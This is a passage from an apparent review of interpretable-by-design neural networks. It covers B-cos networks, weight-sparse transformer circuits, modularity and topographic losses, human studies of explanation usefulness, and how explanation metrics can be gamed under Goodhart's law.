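An ordinary neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights, the sum equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w). The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A neuron can therefore produce a large output because its weights resemble the input or simply because its weights are large. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, removed the second possibility by replacing the sum with

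B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × (the sign of the cosine)

The length of w no longer matters, so the output can't exceed ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in exactly the same direction as the input. The designer chooses the exponent B. For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, the outputs are as follows.

| Direction of the weights | Cosine | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
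| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 4.80 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.39 |

The training loss rewards a high score for the right class and low scores for the others. Since large weights no longer help, the network has to raise the right score by aligning each layer's weights with its inputs. A higher B penalises poor alignment more. In a two-dimensional example, Böhle and colleagues found that with B = 1 the best weights for a class depended on which other class the model had to rule out. With a high B, the best weights pointed towards the class's own examples regardless of the other class.

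The formula also lets the whole network collapse into one linear map per input. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, then

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹ × (ŵ · x)

For a given input, the first factor is a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a table of rescaled weights. Multiplying these tables together gives a single table, W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x. Suppose B = 2 and the first layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (3, 4), they output 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. A second-layer neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) then outputs 3.61. Here W(x) is (0.357, 0.635), so the two inputs contribute 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to 3.61.

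For any given input, many ordinary networks also reduce to a single linear map, but people can rarely interpret it. In B-cos networks, the map for a class tends to look like the object when displayed as an image. The improvement therefore comes from aligning the weights, not from the reduction to a linear map.

To preserve both, Böhle and colleagues removed the activation functions and normalisation steps from standard image classifiers. Each neuron got two sets of weights and passed on the larger output. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changed only a little.

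| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary version | B-cos version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

With longer training and a better schedule, the B-cos DenseNet also reached 74.4%, although the ordinary DenseNet didn't get the same extra training. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

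Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations by putting nine images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the evidence for each class fell on the image of that class. The B-cos maps scored close to the maximum and beat every post-hoc method tested. The grids contained only images that the networks classified correctly with high confidence, and the test measures only whether an explanation points to the right image.

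Explaining an output exactly also doesn't show how it will change when the input changes. Take a single B-cos neuron with weights (1, 0) and B = 2. Its map for the input (3, 4) is (0.6, 0), so the second component contributes nothing. But raising that component from 4 to 5 lowers the output from 1.80 to 1.54, because the input vector then points further away from the weight vector. SENN's gradient penalty discourages this kind of gap between coefficients and slopes, but the B-cos formula doesn't.

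*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues applied it to text. According to Gao and colleagues' survey, Wang's group converts ordinary pretrained language models into B-cos models, then fine-tunes them to make the explanations more faithful.

### Sparse weights

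A B-cos map for a prediction summarises all the layers at once, so it shows which inputs mattered but not the steps in between. Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make those steps readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights fixed at zero. A common explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Giving each neuron only a few connections leaves the network less scope to spread a feature over many neurons.

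After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a table contains (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02) and the limit is two weights, it becomes (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). The limit tightens over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero in the sparsest models. Training still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return. Unlike an L1 penalty, this method fixes the number of connections directly. A smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

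They then measured how much of each model it takes to do a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks that each require choosing between two continuations of a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit is a part of the model made up of nodes and edges. The nodes are individual neurons, the channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

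The search gives every node a switch and minimises

task loss + k × (number of nodes switched on)

where k sets how much each extra node costs. A node that is switched off keeps its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. Because an on-off switch has no slope, the search borrows the slope of a smooth curve. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

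The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for the task.

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improves both circuit size and predictions, because training can choose among more possible connections and each neuron uses fewer of them. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. The team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they consider it infeasible to train the most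 capable models this way. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" but accepts it because zero weights guarantee sparse connections.

### One circuit in full

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals. The first is positive for any quotation mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
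2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back over the text. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current position with a "key" from that token, then copies a weighted average of the tokens' "values". Here the query is constant, the key is the first signal, and the value is the second.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

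Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. Softmax then gives the mark 94% of the attention, so the head copies little else. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them. The team hope that a person could trace such a circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day each.

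Another circuit provided better evidence because researchers could use it to predict a mistake. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. With two opening brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2, and with one it is 0.1. If a nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. The complete model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

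### Whether the circuit belongs to the model

A search for a small set of nodes may find one that does the task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits, this time measured in nodes. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

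Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned such a rule. The circuit for the real pronoun task had about ten nodes. Pruning could also change a node's role, as with one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

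In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of them found only this shortcut. When both names had the same gender, these circuits were always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

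Part of the problem is a normalisation step that rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 towards the right answer and the step divides the total by 10. If the search keeps only two of them, the step may divide by 2 instead, giving two nodes the same effect as ten. When Drori kept the original scale, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which makes circuits smaller and possibly less faithful, so the results don't apply fully to OpenAI's circuits. The results are evidence against the search method rather than training with sparse weights.

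*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) controlled for these problems when testing a method that takes less compute, pruning an ordinary model after training. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. Zhang then limited the rescaling in the circuit search and compared circuits that matched their own models' decisions equally well.

| | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
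|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity (how much more cleanly the weights split into groups than shuffled weights do) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Share of all nodes in a typical circuit | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Share of the remaining weights in a typical circuit | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits contained between a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense ones, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. They had slightly more nodes, and 15% of this model's nodes is about 11,000, far too many to read.

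OpenAI's 16-fold difference is also a count of weights, so some of it may have the same trivial cause. Drori's node counts suggest that sparse training also simplifies the computation, but they come from the search method that Drori criticises. According to Zhang, the contrast arises because sparse training can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that is already organised. Nobody has tested this by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

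Zhang also found that a careful search can identify nodes that matter. After 70% of the weights were pruned without retraining, restoring the pruned weights inside a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%.

Because sparse training takes so much compute, other researchers look for small circuits in ordinary models. Zhang describes work from 2026 in which Yan and colleagues rewrote a language model's weights as products of sparse tables and found smaller circuits at the same fidelity. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the computation in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. If so, researchers may be able to trace some circuits in models that had no special training.

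### Modules

A modularity loss has the coarser aim of dividing a network into groups of neurons that interact little, so that someone can study one group at a time. A simple measure of this interaction is the share of a group's total connection strength that leads out of the group. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, trained simple networks with a penalty for being hard to split, which made them more modular with little loss of accuracy.

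A similar approach gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections, which can make connected neurons form clusters. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

However, groups with few connections between them need not do different jobs. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a loss that discourages interaction between groups. The networks had smaller circuits, but the groups were no more specialised for particular tasks. Zhang cites an experiment on toy networks with built-in modules, where the modules specialised only when they were almost entirely separate.

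Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged an image classifier's units on a grid and penalised differences between neighbours:

L_topo = α × Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring units i and j

Two neighbours with weights (1, 2) and (1, 4) add 4 to the sum, and neighbours with identical weights add nothing. To test the effect, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units most active for a class, copied their values from an image of that class into the network while it processed another image, and measured how much the class's score changed. Without the penalty, the change was 1.68 times as large as for 16 random units. With α = 1, it was 2.79 times as large, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

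The average selectivity of single units barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236 on a scale where 1 means that a unit responds to only one class. The 16 units also remained scattered, with an average distance of 9.9 steps on the grid, compared with 10.6 for randomly chosen units. The penalty seems to have concentrated influence in fewer units, but it hardly gathered them into a region that someone could study separately.

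### An activation function that favours single neurons

Anthropic's softmax linear unit (SoLU), introduced in 2022, was an earlier attempt to make individual neurons readable. It multiplies each neuron's value by the softmax of all the values in the layer. For example, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature that uses one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

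*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that more neurons then responded to a single recognisable concept, and that the model predicted text as well as before. But some features appeared to stay spread over many neurons at low values, and a later normalisation step could enlarge them again, much as in Drori's pruned circuits. Counting readable neurons would miss these features.

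### Finding the meaning afterwards

The main objection to all these designs is that a computation can be simple and still mean nothing to a person. Barbiero and colleagues list three requirements for an interpretable model: each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the concepts must fully determine the output, and the model must combine them in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand clear conditions fails the third requirement because it is too long to follow. A circuit of twelve nodes is short enough, but it fails the first requirement if nobody can name the nodes.

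Defenders can reply that once the computation is small enough, people can work out what its parts mean. OpenAI's researchers named the signals in the quotation-mark circuit only after finding it. Böhle and colleagues used the B-cos maps of individual neurons to identify ones that respond to wheels, faces and eyes. They also found several that respond to watermarks, which can reveal the class if only some classes have them. A designer who lists concepts before training is unlikely to include watermarks, so naming concepts afterwards can expose a shortcut that a fixed list would leave out.

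Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this reply on a larger scale, using single weights. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. For example, one rule was that a weight matters at the words "import" and "from". They checked each rule on new text by switching the weight on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

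Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is 0.0001 when the weight is active only where the rule applies, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If the increase is 0.00095 when the weight is active only where the rule doesn't apply, those places recover 5%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the places outside it recover at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the text. The next table shows the share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

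| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. The true share of weights that can be described may be higher, because the rules used to describe them were short tests on nearby words and couldn't express, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. The measured share also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Each rule describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight does.

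In their test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject a rule if the weight has much effect where the rule doesn't apply. This is an advantage over the usual loss for training named concepts, which does little to prevent leakage. They also run the test on the full model, so a description can't pass merely because it fits a pruned circuit, as a description of Drori's question-detecting node could.

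## Whether the trained properties help people and remain valid measures

Designers usually judge an interpretability loss by the score it improves, such as the number of active concepts or the share of weights with a reliable description. Few of them test whether a better score helps anyone. Participants in Parekh and colleagues' survey on FLINT and in Guide Labs' study of concept names judged whether descriptions fitted, but didn't use the models for a task. Other researchers have asked people to predict a model's output, catch its mistakes or make decisions with its help.

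### Small, transparent models

The largest of these experiments tested conciseness and transparency on their own. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Each person got a model with either two features or eight, and some saw the model's coefficients while others saw only its predictions. The researchers mostly used apartments on which the two models agreed, so that any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

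People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included apartments that the model got badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw that coefficient could have worked out the problem, but in three of the four experiments they corrected the price less than people who didn't see the coefficients. The exception was an experiment in which everyone estimated all the prices before seeing the model. In the last experiment, a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the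 extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

A linear model's coefficients are completely faithful and perfectly stable, and two of them are about as concise as an explanation can get. These properties made the model easier to predict but didn't help people correct it, and a bad explanation can't be the cause. But the participants were laypeople working on one kind of problem, and specialists who know what to look for might do better.

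### What makes an explanation slow to read

A penalty on the number of concepts or features treats each one as an equal burden on the reader. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how long people take to read explanations with different kinds of complexity. The researchers wrote sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. People used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would alter it. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long over any answer.

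| Added to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more concept (a combination of conditions that several rules use) | About 6 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more rule | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9–1.9 seconds, not statistically significant |

Concepts had a significant effect for both foods and medicines, while extra rules and output items had a significant effect for only one of the two. Giving a combination its own name and definition, instead of writing it out each time, made people 8 to 13 seconds slower. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed.

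This suggests that the number of unfamiliar concepts matters more than the length of the explanation, but a loss based on active concepts doesn't distinguish between the two. However, participants saw new concepts in every question. A radiologist who uses the same ten knee concepts every day would probably lose much less time.

### Prototypes and heatmaps

Prototypes should take less study to understand, since a person only has to see that parts of two photographs look alike. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, using ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. They compared these with two heatmap methods. BagNet is interpretable by design and adds up evidence from small regions of the image, while GradCAM is post-hoc. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each.

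In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and had to pick the right class. The table gives the results for bird photographs. The last column covers only birds that the network classified correctly.

| | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Right class chosen from four (guessing: 25%) |
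|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. GradCAM, the post-hoc method, helped them most in choosing between classes. But when the network had misclassified the bird, the share of correct choices fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet, so neither helped people much in finding the right answer.

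BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap. But when Kim and colleagues asked people which class it had chosen, the participants were right only 50.4% of the time on birds that the network had classified correctly. An explanation can therefore completely determine the prediction and still be hard to read.

People's ratings of how similar two image patches looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Hoffmann and colleagues had already shown this mismatch between human and model similarity using altered images, but these patches came from ordinary photographs.

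*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people to put numbers on vague ideas, and that it sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, unlike many of the networks. Kim and colleagues also simplified ProtoTree's decision process because people in a pilot study found the full version overwhelming. They showed people the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. The test may therefore not represent the networks' reasoning fairly, but the full explanations would have been harder to understand.

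People still liked having explanations. On average, they would choose a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9% for a high-risk one. This makes favourable ratings weak evidence that an explanation is useful. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asked two groups of 25 people to rate how well prototypes represented the decisions of a network that drives a simulated racing car. Automatically chosen prototypes scored almost as well as ones people had picked. That is a good reason to automate the choice, but the ratings don't show whether someone can tell when the car is about to make a mistake.

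### Concepts that people can correct

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections to concept bottleneck models by looking up the true concept values. Real users have to notice that a concept is wrong, and they may misjudge it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. Each person classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs of sparrows by species, with two species to choose from. The model used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80% of them.

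| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the label raised accuracy by two to four points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People with concepts did only slightly better than the model would have done alone. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This is some evidence that concepts help people resist the model's mistakes, but the same comparison wasn't significant for sparrows.

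About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). The people who used the feature may simply have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out people who never used the feature made no difference for emails. But they also expected less benefit in the email task, since people were familiar with it and concepts such as "operational tone" are a matter of opinion.

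People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, by 33% to 5% with sparrows and 22% to 9% with emails. But they left most mistakes uncorrected, even though Bogani and colleagues had selected bird photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. Koh and colleagues' simulated gains are therefore an upper estimate of what users would achieve.

Correct changes to a model's concepts may not help either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosing skin conditions and 104 laypeople playing blackjack. Participants' changes often made the concepts more accurate, but they improved the final answers only for a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Blackjack players who changed concepts agreed with the models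 more often, but their own accuracy didn't improve significantly.

The doctors, by contrast, agreed with the model's initial diagnosis in 82% of cases when they changed no concepts and 66% when they changed one. The model was right about 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with it. Because seven doctors made all the changes, the study can't separate the two explanations.

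### Which property helps depends on the task

The experiments with apartment prices and alien rules varied how much people had to read, but not how faithful or stable the explanations were. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) varied faithfulness, conciseness and stability. Each explanation listed one weight per input feature. One version was as faithful as possible. The others were as faithful as they could be while also being concise (few non-zero weights), stable (the same weights for similar inputs), or both.

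The researchers tested the explanations first on simulated users, which were small decision trees, and then on people. The people judged the health of invented aliens using an explanation presented as advice from an "alien researcher". Of 287 people, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about ten for each combination of task and explanation.

| Task | Best for the simulated users | Result for all the people |
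|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a forbidden feature affected the output | Faithful | Faithful beat every other version |
| Decide whether a change to the input would raise or lower the output | Stable | Stable beat only the concise version |
| Predict the output | Faithful and concise about equal | Faithful beat only the version that was both concise and stable |
| Predict the output under time pressure | Concise | No significant differences |

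The functions used in the tasks explain these results. In the forbidden-feature task, the feature's weight was often as small as 0.05, so a concise explanation would leave it out. In the task about changes, the output followed a long trend with ripples on top. Suppose a risk score generally rises with pulse rate but falls slightly around the patient's current pulse. A faithful explanation at that point gives pulse rate a negative weight, which would mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a large increase. A stable explanation ignores the ripple and shows the trend.

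Only 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted appeared among all participants. Nofshin and colleagues report 13 among the best-performing half of each group, including an advantage of concise over faithful explanations under time pressure. But that half is only about five people per group, and they were selected by their performance, which the study was meant to explain. The results for stability are also hard to interpret, because many people who saw stable explanations did well in the second task by ignoring them and working out the function from the training examples. Stable weights barely changed from one alien to the next, so they may have been easy to ignore.

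The result for forbidden features is the best supported, and it is enough to show that conciseness can be harmful. An auditor looking for illegal use of gender needs the small weights that a concise explanation omits. The study's results for the other properties are plausible hypotheses that need testing with larger groups.

### When a measure becomes a target

Even if a designer knows which property users need and has a score that tracks it, training on that score may break the link between them. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it. The score tracks the property in ordinary models because they were not trained to raise the score. Training on the score reinforces any change that raises it, whether or not the property improves.

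This can happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic's SoLU, for example, appeared to leave some features spread over many neurons at low values, where a count of readable neurons would miss them. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, describe a similar problem in concept bottleneck models trained to be accurate and to use few concepts. Suppose a photograph contains five of 100 possible concepts, and a model activates five, only one of them correctly. It misses four concepts and wrongly activates four, so its concept accuracy is 92%, even though four of the five concepts in its explanation are false. Panousis and Marcos found that models often reached high accuracy on the main task by using wrong concepts that happened to distinguish the classes.

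The proposed combined score, Clarity, also takes into account precision, the share of active concepts that are right (20% in the example). In the paper's study with human participants, Clarity matched people's trust better than the usual scores did. Precision is a sensible addition, but trust is a doubtful standard, because people accepted many wrong predictions in HIVE.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a score can move while the explanations stay the same. They studied explanations that highlight words in a text, and two common measures of faithfulness. Let p be the model's confidence in the label it predicted from the whole text:

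comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(highlighted words alone) − p(whole text)

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the highlighted words, which suggests that they were necessary. Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident with nothing else. (ERASER, the benchmark that introduced these measures, subtracts the other way round for sufficiency, so there a low score is good.)

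A model is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words. Suppose it is 60% confident when given only those words.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, whole text | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence, without the highlighted words | 0.4 | 0 |
| Confidence, highlighted words alone | 0.6 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
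| Sufficiency | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Hsia and colleagues altered the model by putting a detector in front of it. The detector can usually recognise a text with words missing, because such a text rarely looks like a normal review. It passes whole reviews to the original model, so their predictions and explanations don't change. It sets the confidence to 1 for a text containing only the highlighted words and to 0 for a text without them. The two scores then add up to 1, the highest possible total. The confidence on the whole text cancels out of this total, which therefore depends only on how the model handles edited texts that no user would submit.

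On real film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89, while the model's classification score stayed at 92.4. Even the comprehensiveness of randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best unaltered method.

Another test, EVAL-X, tries to avoid this problem by training a separate model on texts with random words missing, then having it predict the right label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues got around this test by taking the original model's prediction and highlighting the words in the review most typical of that label. With ten words, the separate model was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original model's 92.5% to pass. The highlighted words reflected the model's answer rather than its reasons for it, like the green or violet node in which the graph networks encoded their decision.

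The experiment shows that a network trained to maximise these scores could succeed by treating edited texts differently from unedited ones. It doesn't show how often ordinary training distorts the scores, because the detector was built deliberately. Guide Labs trains on masked text, which makes edited inputs familiar to the model, but the model can still distinguish them from unedited ones.

Hsia and colleagues accept that optimizing for a target can work. Years of work to lower the error on ImageNet produced real progress in computer vision, because doing well required better vision. They think a sound measure of explanations may still be possible, and point out that researchers proposed and rejected many definitions of privacy before settling on a rigorous one.

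### Checking by intervention

One way to address Goodhart's law is to test an explanation by changing the model. If an explanation lists "brown wing" as a reason for a prediction, someone can switch that concept off and see whether the prediction changes as expected. In a concept bottleneck, this test changes the values that produce the prediction, so it doesn't depend on how the model handles text with parts removed.

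In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) support this kind of test because it can prove a claim about a model wrong. But they list several problems with current interventions, mostly for features that researchers find inside language models after training. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. Different features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no way to tell which is the real cause.

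An intervention can also fail to show what a feature means. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the system choose the masculine form, which is proved by switching it off and seeing the translation change. But the neuron could represent "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would not. Only sentences unlike the training data, such as one about a male nurse, can distinguish the two.

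A feature's role may also change with the kind of text. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in text formatted as a chat, but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. A successful intervention is therefore evidence about inputs like the ones tested.

Designers can also train models on the results of interventions, so those results may stop being a valid measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. Concept embedding models are trained with corrected concepts, so they can respond well to corrections for the wrong reason. Setting concepts to deliberately false values is a harder test because the models were not trained to pass it.

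## Conflicts between the properties when they are optimised together

Most designers train for several properties at once by adding up a loss for each, so training may lower one loss by raising another. Designers also use the same names for different losses, which makes it hard to compare designs and see which properties conflict.

### One name, several losses

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola and Parekh and colleagues both want fidelity and diversity, but SENN and FLINT train for different things under those names.

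| Name | In SENN | In FLINT |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The concepts keep the relevant information about the input | Output: the interpreter gives the predictor's answer. Input: the decoder can rebuild the image |
| Diversity | A few non-overlapping concepts represent each input, which SENN encourages through sparsity | Different inputs use different concepts, so that the whole dictionary is used |

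SENN needs no counterpart to output fidelity, because its explanation produces the prediction. SENN's diversity is closer to FLINT's conciseness than to FLINT's diversity. If every image in a batch activates the same single concept, SENN's sparsity penalty is low, but diversity as FLINT defines it is poor. In VisCoIN, diversity means that the weights computing different concepts are perpendicular.

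FLINT's two kinds of fidelity can conflict. A high weight on output fidelity produced class-exclusive concepts, which led to a high reconstruction loss.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, collected dozens of published formulas and found that papers often use one term for different quantities, or different terms for the same quantity. They sorted nearly all the formulas into four families: robustness (another name for stability), faithfulness, complexity, and homogeneity, which means that explanations are equally good for different groups of inputs, such as men and women.

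Formulas within a family can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose an explanation is a single weight, and someone checks how much it changes within 0.1 of an input on either side. One method's weight jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.01 on one side and is otherwise constant. Another's rises steadily, by 10 per unit of distance.

| Measure of instability | Jumping weight | Steadily rising weight |
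|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1 | 1 |
| Largest ratio of change to distance | 100 | 10 |
| Average change | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The two methods score the same on the largest change, but the steady method scores better on the ratio and the jumping method scores better on the average. The formulas for all three measures are in the catalogue.

Faithfulness formulas also differ in whether they penalise an explanation for including features that don't matter or for leaving out features that do. For example, an alarm might go off if there is smoke or heat, in a room that has both. An explanation that lists only smoke is perfectly sufficient, because smoke alone would set off the alarm. But it gets the worst score for comprehensiveness, because the heat would still set off the alarm if the smoke were removed.

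The catalogue's complexity measures include an entropy formula by Bhatt and colleagues that divides each weight by the total instead of applying softmax, as FLINT's does. Their formula gives an entropy of 0 for both the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 0), whereas FLINT's gives 1.27 and 0.26. For (7, 3, 3, 3), their formula gives 1.30, but FLINT's gives 0.26 again, as if only one concept were active. Their formula is closer to what a reader would call concise, though it is undefined when every concept is inactive.

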